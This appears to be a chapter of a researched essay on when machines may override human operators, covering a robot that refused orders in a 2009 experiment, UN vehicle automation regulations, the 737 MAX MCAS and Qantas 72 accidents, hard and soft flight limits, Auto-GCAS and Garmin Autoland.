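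*Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, by Schermerhorn and Scheutz, describes a 2009 experiment in which a robot refused orders. Ten students imagined that they were exploring a planet with the robot. They solved multiplication problems, which stood for measuring rocks, and directed the robot by voice to a place where it could transmit their results. The mission failed if the robot did not transmit them within four minutes.

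In one condition the robot always obeyed, while in the other it gave each goal a priority calculated from its importance and urgency. Obeying orders kept the same priority, but finding a transmission point and sending the data became more urgent as time ran out. After 150 seconds the robot would start searching by itself, and after 195 seconds it would start the transmission. During this final phase it could refuse orders that interfered, and it explained why, for example that it could not stop because it was looking for a transmission point.

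Participants completed an average of 2.6 out of 3 missions with this robot and 0.8 out of 3 with the obedient one (p < 0.001). They gave it fewer orders, 54 instead of 80. They also solved more problems correctly, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated it higher for helpfulness (7.3 against 3.4) and for acting like a team member (7.0 against 3.5).

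The robot refused at least one order from nine of the ten participants. Even so, participants rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always obeyed (4.6 against 4.7). By contrast, the drivers in Inagaki and Sheridan's account resisted a car that blocked their lane change. The robot's explanations may have helped, and so may the fact that its refusals usually served the mission. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a further study of "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's own decisions would harm the mission. They also thought people might be less tolerant of a disobedient robot in the same room.

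The robot refused because time was short, not because it judged its operator unfit. A person may accept "I cannot stop right now" more easily than "you are too stressed to drive", particularly if the second statement is wrong.

### Heart rate and gaze as the trigger

In Toulouse, Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues (2024) tested a robot that used bodily signals to decide who should drive, reported in *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*. They used a computer game in which a person and a robot put out burning trees for ten minutes. The operator also had to repair leaks in a water pool and keep it full, and in manual mode had to drive the robot too. In automatic mode the robot drove itself, so the operator could concentrate on the pool.

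The researchers used recordings from 18 people whose robot had changed mode at random every ten seconds. They labelled every moment of the lowest-scoring quarter of missions as poor performance and every moment of the highest-scoring quarter as good. They then trained programs to distinguish good from poor performance using heart rate, heart-rate variability, eye movements, key presses and the state of the game. During a new mission, the system combined successive readings to estimate the probability that the team was performing well. The robot switched to automatic mode when this probability fell too low and gave control back to the operator when it recovered.

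Twenty-six new participants played under four arrangements. They could not change the mode themselves in any of them.

| Who drove the robot | Average fires put out | Lowest score | Median workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed at random | 17.9 | 4 | 61 |
| Always the operator | 22.7 | 6 | 71 |
| Depended on the estimated state | 23.4 | 14 | 65 |
| Always the robot | 25.6 | 9 | 40 |

The state-dependent system was significantly better than random switching, but this is a weak comparison because changing mode for no reason may itself disrupt people. The system was not significantly better than leaving the operator in control throughout, although its lowest score was much higher than the lowest score among operators who always drove. This may mean it helped people who were struggling, as the robot did with Jiang and Odom's simulated novice, but a single lowest score is weak evidence.

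The average was highest when the robot drove all the time. Angelotti and colleagues leave this arrangement out of their main comparison because it gives the person an easier task and they think critical missions need an operator who stays alert and in control. Those are sensible reasons for a designer to reject it, but by the threshold formula, a heart-rate monitor adds nothing to the decision if the robot drives better than a typical fit operator.

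The programs were also less accurate on new people than on the earlier participants' data, where their balanced accuracy had been about 67%. In the new experiment, when the operator was driving with the alarms on, the programs flagged 81% of the moments from low-scoring missions, but also 62% of those from high-scoring ones. When the robot was driving with the alarms on, which is when the system has to decide whether to return control, balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing.

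Heart-rate variability was among the most influential inputs. The system measured it relative to each person's resting level, but one participant's resting level varied as much as eightfold between missions. The labels were also crude, because someone who scores badly over ten minutes may still have driven well for five of them. Angelotti and colleagues suggest collecting more data and letting operators set the mode whenever they want in a later version of the game. That version could show what happens when a person asks for control while the system rates their performance as poor.

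Recent studies of robot operators, such as *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, have used bodily signals to evaluate designs rather than control robots. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* recommends using such signals in real time to reduce operators' workload. But its participants worked harder in uncomfortable temperatures without performing worse, so a robot that took over in response to that effort would have overridden unimpaired operators.

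## When may a car refuse to give the wheel back?

One takeover rule for cars already has legal force under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving cars with an automated lane keeping system. Such a system is a form of conditional automation, so the driver may watch a film on the car's screen until the car signals them to take over.

The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (United Nations, 2021) entered into force in January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. Countries that apply the regulation must accept some approvals under the original version until September 2027, so both versions remain in use.

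In the regulation, an "override" is an input by which the driver prevails over the car. The car already has control, and the rules determine when it must offer control to the driver, must yield to the driver's input or may resist that input.

### From the last blink to a standstill

Under the 2023 version, the car must monitor whether the driver is available, meaning able to take over. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must ask them to take over. For a driver who stays belted in the seat, the sequence is longer:

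1. The car looks for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver operates. The driver counts as unavailable unless at least two such signs have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds.
2. The car immediately gives a warning, which continues until the driver responds.
3. If the warning has lasted 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, a signal telling the driver to take over. Any film on the car's screen stops. Within four seconds the demand must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel, such as vibration.
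4. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and comes to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the start of the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after blinking, and the car uses the full 30 and 15 seconds and then waits the minimum 10. At 130 km/h, it will travel about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds before it starts to brake. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², normally the most the car should aim for in this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds.

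That is almost as slow as the railway vigilance device described earlier, but the car is still steering and braking for itself. The delay matters more if the car is approaching something it cannot handle. Before a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop in time if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem.

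Requiring two signs makes it harder for an unconscious driver to pass by accident, as the driver at Waterfall did with the pedal. The two signs may still fail together, because one camera can supply both and sunglasses could hide both blinking and eye closure. If the car can monitor fewer than two signs, it must give the warning it would give an unavailable driver. It could not fall back on detecting a hand on the wheel, the way a Tesla reportedly did in British Columbia.

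The paragraphs on availability set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. Manufacturers must instead satisfy the organisation that tests the car. As with drowsiness warnings, the lack of a minimum is less worrying than it would be for an override, because a fit driver can end the warning by responding. If the driver ignores it, the car prompts them to drive.

### What happens when the driver acts

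A driver can also take over without waiting for a demand. The car must have an off switch that is always visible while the system is active. The switch needs protection against accidental use, such as a double press, and the car must make sure the driver is holding the steering wheel when the system switches off. The regulation doesn't require the car to check where the driver is looking.

Other actions have different effects:

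| What the driver does | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Turns the wheel hard enough for long enough | Switches the system off, unless it suppresses the input |
| Brakes harder than the car while holding the wheel | Switches the system off |
| Brakes harder than the car without holding the wheel | Slows as the driver wants, keeps steering and issues a transition demand |
| Accelerates without holding the wheel | May speed up within the system's limits, and issues a transition demand |
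| Uses the indicator | Keeps driving and issues a transition demand |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a demand, while attentive | Switches the system off |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a demand, while inattentive | Keeps driving |

A driver counts as attentive if the car confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, that they are looking at the rear-view mirrors, or that their head movements are directed mainly towards driving. Manufacturers may use other criteria that are equally safe.

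The steering threshold for taking back control must also vary with the driver's attentiveness, among other factors. The threshold has to include both a force and a duration, but the regulation gives no figures. It also doesn't specify whether inattention raises or lowers the threshold, though presumably an inattentive driver has to steer harder or for longer. This resembles Inagaki and Sheridan's soft protection.

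The last row of the table is the closest the regulation comes to refusing control because of the driver's state. A driver might wake during a transition demand and grab the wheel while still looking down at a phone. The car keeps driving until the driver looks up at the road, uses the off switch or turns the wheel firmly. The condition seems designed to make sure that somebody is driving, more than to exclude bad drivers, since a sleeping driver's hand can fall on the wheel.

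The car may resist more strongly when a crash is close. The United Nations text defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, which can mean braking as hard as possible or swerving. If the driver tries to switch the system off during this manoeuvre, the car may wait until the risk has passed before doing so. Braking fully from 130 km/h to a stop takes about four or five seconds on a dry road, so the delay will usually be short.

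The car may also weaken or suppress a driver's steering, brake or accelerator input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk. This is comparable to the limits that some airliners place on pilots' inputs. The car must record each suppression with the date and time. Delaying deactivation and suppressing inputs are both optional, so a manufacturer could build a car that does neither.

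None of these conditions depends on workload, stress or emotion. An angry driver with a racing heart who looks at the road and turns the wheel will normally get control at once. So will a drunk driver, unless the car also has an alcohol lockout. Availability and attentiveness do concern the driver's state, but the car detects them from visible behaviour, and if either is missing it prompts the driver or waits for a glance. Except in severe failures, for which manufacturers may devise separate strategies, the car may resist an attentive driver who is determined to take over only when there is danger.

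### The promise in the introduction

According to the regulation's introduction, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". This conflicts with the paragraphs that let the car delay deactivation and suppress inputs.

For manufacturers, the detailed paragraphs probably take precedence over the introduction, because a car qualifies for approval if it meets the requirements of paragraphs 5 to 9. The paragraph on suppression also begins by setting aside the ordinary rules on steering, braking and accelerating, so the drafters evidently meant it as an exception. The text on delayed deactivation is less clear. It seems to cover the off switch, but another paragraph lists deactivation by the driver as one way an emergency manoeuvre can end.

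The introduction misleads drivers in the situations where they are most likely to test it. A driver who has learned that they can always take over may interpret a resisting wheel as a fault and fight it.

The rule still favours the driver much more than the threshold formula alone would. Where the regulation sets no specific test, the car should perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. If a car did so everywhere, its expected loss M would be low enough for the formula to let it refuse control to every driver. Yet the regulation lets drivers take over without giving a reason. That makes sense if one counts W, the wrong of overriding a competent person, or doubts that an approved car always drives as well as its approval implies.

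### A startled driver steers towards an occupied lane

A driver might be watching a film at 110 km/h when a lorry sounds its horn. The driver grabs the wheel and pulls left, towards a car directly alongside. The system must be able to detect vehicles across the full width of the neighbouring lanes, so it should detect that car.

The car has not issued a transition demand, so taking hold of the wheel does not switch the system off. The driver must pull hard enough and for long enough to pass the system's threshold. A brief jerk may be too short, especially if the car sets a higher threshold for a driver who is still watching the film. If the pull falls short, the car stays in its lane.

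If the driver keeps pulling, the outcome depends on whether the risk of a collision already counts as imminent. Suppose both cars are 4.5 metres long, travel at the same speed and are 1.7 metres apart. To avoid contact by braking alone, the driver's car must fall back by its own length. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², this takes

√(2 × 4.5 / 5) ≈ 1.3 seconds.

If the swerve closes the gap at 2 metres per second, the cars will touch in 0.85 seconds, so the risk is imminent from the start and the car may suppress the steering. If the gap closes at 1 metre per second, they will touch in 1.7 seconds, and the risk becomes imminent only after the car has moved about 35 centimetres sideways.

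In the slower swerve, the driver's steering may pass the threshold during those first 35 centimetres and switch the system off. Under a literal reading of the rule, it is the system that may suppress the driver's inputs, so this power would end once the system is off. The regulation partly fills this gap by requiring other safety functions, such as emergency steering, to stay on when automated lane keeping switches off.

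The car suppresses the driver's steering only while the danger lasts. Once the other car has passed, the same pull on the wheel will steer the car again, so the driver loses control of one movement for perhaps a second or two. Because danger triggers the suppression, the car also doesn't need to determine whether the driver is impaired.

It can still be wrong about the road. The driver may have looked up and seen a ladder in the lane that the car's sensors missed. Let q be the probability that the driver is avoiding something the car has not detected, A the loss from hitting it, and B the loss from hitting the car alongside. If suppressing the steering leads to the first collision whenever such an obstacle exists, and allowing it always leads to the second, suppression is better when

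q × A < B.

If hitting the ladder would be three times as bad as hitting the other car, the car should suppress the steering only if q is below one third. The driver's gaze is useful evidence because someone who was looking at the road when they swerved is more likely to have seen an obstacle than someone who was watching a film. The paragraph on suppression does not require the car to consider the driver's gaze or compare the two collisions. When the car itself swerves across a lane marking, however, the regulation requires the manoeuvre to be at least as safe as braking.

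### How a driver who recovers regains control

A driver who faints and regains consciousness during a minimum-risk manoeuvre can take over before the car has stopped. As with a transition demand, the driver need only hold the wheel and look at the road, or use the off switch.

If the car has already stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car does not move again without manual input. The driver can drive away at once but cannot use automated lane keeping again until they restart the engine.

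The car thus locks the driver out of the automation but still lets them drive. Like Tesla's lockout after repeated warnings, this discourages people from sleeping while the car drives. It does little to stop a driver who is still confused after a seizure from steering off the hard shoulder into fast traffic. Once the car has stopped, there is time for a more demanding test than a glance at the road, but the regulation does not require one.

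A compulsory test would be risky in some places, though. The car should stop where the risk is lowest, which will sometimes be in its own motorway lane. Waiting there is dangerous, so M is high and a driver who has merely overslept should be able to move the car quickly. M is lower on a hard shoulder, so a short test would be easier to justify there. Any system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which should make stops in a live lane less common.

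*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers cars that only assist the driver. These systems steer and control speed, but the driver must keep supervising them and remains responsible. The car monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must come to a complete stop. The regulation defines the assistance as not limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any time, so a driver who recovers can take back control by steering or using the pedals.

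According to the same text, driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver who stares at the road while thinking about an argument looks engaged. Regulation 157's test of attentiveness has the same weakness, because someone who has just woken may face the road before they understand what is happening on it.

### The wider regulation due in 2027

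A broader regulation will probably take effect around the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including fully driverless ones, on 24 June 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object to the binding version, Regulation No. 185. The regulation will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object.

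A parallel text covers countries such as the United States and China, which belong to a different agreement. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), an article by lawyers at Covington, explains that this text doesn't bind a country until that country writes it into its own law.

Under the new rules, some automated features need a fallback user, a person who takes over when the car signals, and others do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle software company, reports that a car with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must reach a safe and controlled state. A proposal from the engineering association SAE, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that both kinds of feature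 must aim to stop in a safe place.

AUTOCRYPT describes the readiness check for cases where the car requests a takeover. If the check also applied when the user requests control, it would be a stronger ground for refusal than anything in Regulation 157, under which the off switch works without an attention check.

Gaze remains one of the criteria. A provision on users refers to looking at "the driving task relevant area". Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. A user might need to have looked at one of these zones or several, depending on the feature and the situation. This could improve on Regulation 157, under which a look at the road ahead is enough, because a driver about to change lanes should also have checked the mirror.

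The draft may differ more from Regulation 157 in how it treats driver inputs. In May 2026, Covington's lawyers wrote that the draft requires systems to have safeguards against foreseeable misuse, "such as disabling manual controls when the ADS [automated driving system] is active". The most natural reading is that disabling the controls is one of the safeguards. A car that did this would suppress every input while driving itself, whereas Regulation 157 allows suppression only when an input is about to cause a crash. Disabling the controls could be sensible in a robotaxi, where a passenger might grab the wheel, but it would be harder to defend in a car whose fallback user is supposed to step in.

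In May 2026, the working group that drafted the text listed deactivation among the provisions that need amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It also listed the transition from automated driving to driver assistance, when a person might think the car is still doing all the driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group has asked for a mandate to draft at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. Its next session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, will discuss user safety and these transitions.

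Regulation 157 gives every manufacturer the same limits of 30, 15 and 10 seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe. Manufacturers may therefore have more freedom to decide when a car should resist its driver, and two approved cars could respond differently to the same pull on the wheel. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA says it wants the role of the fallback user to be transparent and consistent across regulations. Consistency matters to anyone who changes cars, because they might otherwise learn only in an emergency what they must do before the new car gives back the wheel.

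## What happens when a machine overrides a pilot who is fit to fly?

Airliners limited pilots' inputs long before cars could suppress a driver's steering. Airliners also carry flight recorders, so after an accident investigators can usually work out what the machine and the pilots each did. Most systems that override pilots use danger triggers and never assess the pilot's condition. These systems can still override a fit pilot by responding to a danger that does not exist, as happened on Lion Air Flight 610, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and Qantas Flight 72.

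All three accidents began with a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Sensors on the outside of the fuselage measure this angle. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the nose must come down for the aircraft to recover.

### MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610

The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX were larger than those of earlier 737s and would have made the control column too easy to pull back as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

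On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Bali installed a replacement sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, found that it read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly. The next morning, after the pilots took off from Jakarta and retracted the flaps, the same cycle repeated itself:

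1. From the false reading, the software calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall.
2. MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. The captain pressed a switch that trims the nose up, meaning that it tilts the stabilizer the other way. This stopped MCAS and reset it.
4. Five seconds after the captain released the switch, the reading was still high, so MCAS started again.

MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain reversed most of each movement and held the aircraft at roughly 5,000 feet, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming this had required. The stabilizer was then at 5.4 units, where 0 is fully nose-down. The first officer pulled hard on the column but trimmed too little.

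| Local time | MCAS pushed the nose down for | First officer then trimmed up for | Lowest stabilizer setting | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | Not stated |
| 6:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

By the end the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea about a minute after the first officer had taken control, and all 189 people on board died. The pull on the column had peaked at 103 pounds. Under US rules, a pilot should never need to pull with more than 75, even briefly.

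### Why the pilots could not prevail

The pilots naturally pulled back on the control column. On a 737 this normally stops any nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to lower the nose while the pilot is pulling it up. The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor. But the manuals did not mention MCAS, and a software error had disabled the alert for disagreement between the two sensors. The pilots were also dealing with several other warnings and eight heading changes from air traffic control.

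Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before. They used the cutout switches and landed safely, but they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. Unlike the next crew, they had a captain who had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer, and an off-duty crew on board who helped in the cockpit. Their report left out the stall warning and the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn of either.

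None of KNKT's 89 findings is that either pilot was incapacitated. Yet the captain showed what KNKT calls typical markers of high workload. He gave short answers, strayed from his assigned heading and did not manage the aircraft's speed. A workload detector might well have classified him as impaired while he was keeping the aircraft in the air. Much of the captain's workload came from MCAS itself, so the override helped make a fit pilot look impaired.

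Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds and trim away its effects. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. They tested stabilizer movements of 0.6 degrees in the simulator, although the final design allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated a false activation as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The safety case therefore depended on pilots being able to correct the errors of a system that Boeing had not told them about.

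The fault was rare. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings, mostly false ones caused by bad angle-of-attack readings, in over 240 million 737 flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. But airline pilots also very rarely come close to a real stall with the flaps retracted, so false activations could still make up a large share of all activations.

Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, which would have prevented every activation on the Lion Air flight. It also lets MCAS act only once each time the angle rises, and limits its strength so that a pilot can always counteract it by pulling back on the column.

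### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Before these changes took effect, a second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019), the left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Investigators disagree about what broke the sensor. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the sensor's vane had come off after hitting something, most likely a bird. In their final report, Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical problems, a finding the NTSB calls "unsupported by evidence", as Flightradar24 reports.

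Unlike the Lion Air crew, these pilots used the cutout switches. But by then the stabilizer was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, which probably made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They apparently reconnected the trim motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB notes that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months earlier. Even when pilots know how to override a machine, doing so can therefore fail if the machine has already put the aircraft in a state they cannot correct by hand.

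### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. Airbus had protected it against a single bad sensor by having three separate units supply the angle of attack and the flight computers compare them. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, explains how one faulty unit still caused two dives.

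The computers normally averaged the first two readings. If either differed sharply from the other two readings, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single false reading, or spike. But the faulty unit produced many spikes, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, the second could get through as the stored value expired. The computers then calculated that the aircraft was in danger of stalling and commanded the nose down.

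The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first without effect. The machine's command lasted less than two seconds, but the aircraft pitched to about 8 degrees nose-down, lost 650 feet and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew could not rule out a third dive, so they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed there 50 minutes after the first dive.

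The ATSB judged the pilots' responses timely and appropriate. During the dive, they could not counter the nose-down command because the sidestick sends requests to the computers, which were giving priority to preventing a stall. They recovered quickly once the command ended. With MCAS, pilots could overcome each activation, but the system kept reactivating. The harm from a wrong override depends on how strongly the machine resists, how long the override lasts and whether it recurs.

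This was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, and Airbus has since redesigned the filter. The accident also shows that requiring sensors to agree has limits. The other two units worked normally throughout, but the rule for handling the disagreement had a gap that neither reviews nor simulations had revealed.

### Hard and soft limits

The A330's stall protection is one of several limits that stop pilots from flying the aircraft outside the range its designers consider safe. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for a pilots' union, distinguishes hard limits from soft ones. Airbus uses hard limits, so while they are working, a pilot cannot stall the aircraft, bank it too steeply, fly it too fast or overstress it, however far they move the stick. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, which make the controls heavier and sound warnings, but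 a pilot can exceed them by pulling harder. Inagaki and Sheridan's hard and soft protection for cars follows the same distinction.

The best argument for hard limits is that they let pilots react without hesitation. If a warning sounds of a mountain ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and leave the computers to find the steepest safe climb. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull almost to the point of a stall and hold it there. Rogers cites the accident report's estimate that an American Airlines crew who hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 could have climbed to 300 feet above the point of impact with perfect control.

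Airbus (2023) reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% in the latest generations of aircraft with such protections. These aircraft are also better in other ways, so the protections may not account for the whole drop. Airbus's examples of protected aircraft include the 777, which has soft limits, so the figure is not evidence that hard limits work better than soft ones.

The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, and its wheels skimmed over the water. To stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the computers allowed it only when there was enough weight on both main wheels. The plane was already on the ground, but this rule kept the pilots from slowing down in time, and two people died. Rogers argues that preventing pilot error in this way may only replace it with design error.

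Pilots also want to be able to damage an aircraft if that is the only way to save it. Airliners normally have a load limit of 2.5 g, or two and a half times the force of gravity. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Rogers as saying that structural integrity is "more severely compromised by terrain impact" than by exceeding such limits. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled well over 2.5 g to recover from the dive. The recovery supports soft limits, but a limit on how steeply the aircraft could bank might have prevented the dive.

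One can state the choice roughly as follows. Let E be the number of accidents that pilots would cause by exceeding a limit if nothing discouraged them, and s the share of these that a soft limit prevents. Let N be the number of accidents that pilots could avoid only by exceeding the limit, and F the number that occur because a false reading triggers the limit and the pilots cannot override it. If all the accidents are equally bad, a hard limit is better when

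(1 − s) × E > N + F.

Suppose E is 10 and a soft limit prevents 80% of these accidents. A hard limit would then prevent two more, so it is worth having only if it causes fewer than two. A more effective soft limit makes a hard limit harder to justify because it leaves fewer accidents to prevent.

Rogers describes flight tests of how well pilots could pull up from terrain in an A330 and a 777. Pilots reached the target climb more quickly and consistently with hard limits. The 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage in these tests. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits because pilots might need the aircraft's full capability in an unforeseen situation, but they called this a subjective judgement. In terms of the formula, they believed N was larger than tests of foreseen emergencies could reveal.

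Nine years before the Qantas accident, Rogers also warned that a false stall warning could leave pilots without control of the aircraft if they had no way to override the system. The 777 has a guarded switch that disconnects its main flight computers, and Rogers noted that Airbus offered no comparably easy way to do this. Soft limits also have a weakness, since they preserve a pilot's authority only if the pilot can supply the force needed to override them. The Lion Air first officer was free to keep pulling against MCAS, but 103 pounds of force was not enough to overcome it.

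### Auto-GCAS

The F-16 fighter originally had hard limits too, which prevented pilots from recovering from a type of stall that its designers had not predicted. The manufacturer later added a manual override. The F-16 now carries the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), one of the most successful systems for taking control from a pilot.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious. Tight turns can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot pass out within seconds. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an Air Force Research Laboratory article, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths result from flying into the ground.

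Auto-GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. The system does nothing as long as this escape path clears the terrain by a set margin. When the margin is about to disappear, the system takes control and flies the escape path. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

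Suppose a jet is flying at 200 metres per second and descending at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 g, it will lose about 100 metres during the roll and 140 metres during the pull-up. Over flat ground, the system can therefore wait until the jet is about 240 metres up, plus the safety margin. From 240 metres, the jet would hit the ground in 2.4 seconds without a recovery.

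A conscious pilot who has seen the ground will nearly always have pulled up by then. A pilot's failure to pull up therefore serves the same purpose as a train driver's failure to answer a prompt, although the system never prompts the pilot or measures their condition. If it acted five seconds earlier, at 740 metres, it would interrupt many pilots who were about to pull up anyway. These nuisance activations would be especially common in training for low-level attacks, and pilots might switch the system off in response.

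The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when necessary to avoid hitting the ground. The designers accepted that the system would miss some crashes in order to avoid overriding fit pilots. The pilot can also cancel a recovery, normally by holding down a switch on the control stick. This lets a pilot who knows the map is wrong stop the recovery, but it requires the pilot to be conscious.

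In May 2016 a trainee from an allied air force lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto-GCAS detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the trainee survived and later met the engineers who had tested the system. Popular Science describes two more F-16 pilots whom the system saved after they passed out over Nevada, about six months apart.

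Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three single-seat F-22s, so the system has probably saved at least 16 pilots. One of the F-22 pilots was disoriented over Alaska, so the system also helps people who are awake but do not understand what the aircraft is doing. According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain. If it can prevent the same share of fatal terrain crashes, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

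These counts exclude nuisance activations, so they cannot show how often the system overrides a pilot who does not need help. A mistaken override should usually do little harm, because the aircraft climbs for a few seconds and the pilot then regains control. It could be more harmful in combat, where an unwanted climb might expose the aircraft to enemy fire.

### Garmin Autoland

An airline pilot can take over from an incapacitated colleague, but many small aircraft have only one pilot. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, introduced Autoland in 2019 for use when nobody on board can fly. The system announces the emergency by radio, chooses an airport, flies there and lands.

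The Air Current reports that a pilot or passenger can activate Autoland with a single button, and that it can also activate by itself. For example, it does so when the automatic descent that begins if the cabin loses pressure has continued for some time. This is an indirect state trigger. At high altitude, people without extra oxygen lose consciousness within minutes, so low cabin pressure is a reason to suspect that the pilot can no longer fly. A pilot who is still fit can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

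Garmin's Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Autoland landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and nobody was hurt. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a Garmin statement confirming the activation and successful landing. According to Good Morning America (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration said that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had been activated.

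The aircraft broadcast automated messages that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says this was wrong. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports the company's explanation that both pilots were conscious and deliberately left the system in control as a "conservative judgment". The operator also says that Autoland engaged automatically, so the "crew decision" in the headline was to let it continue.

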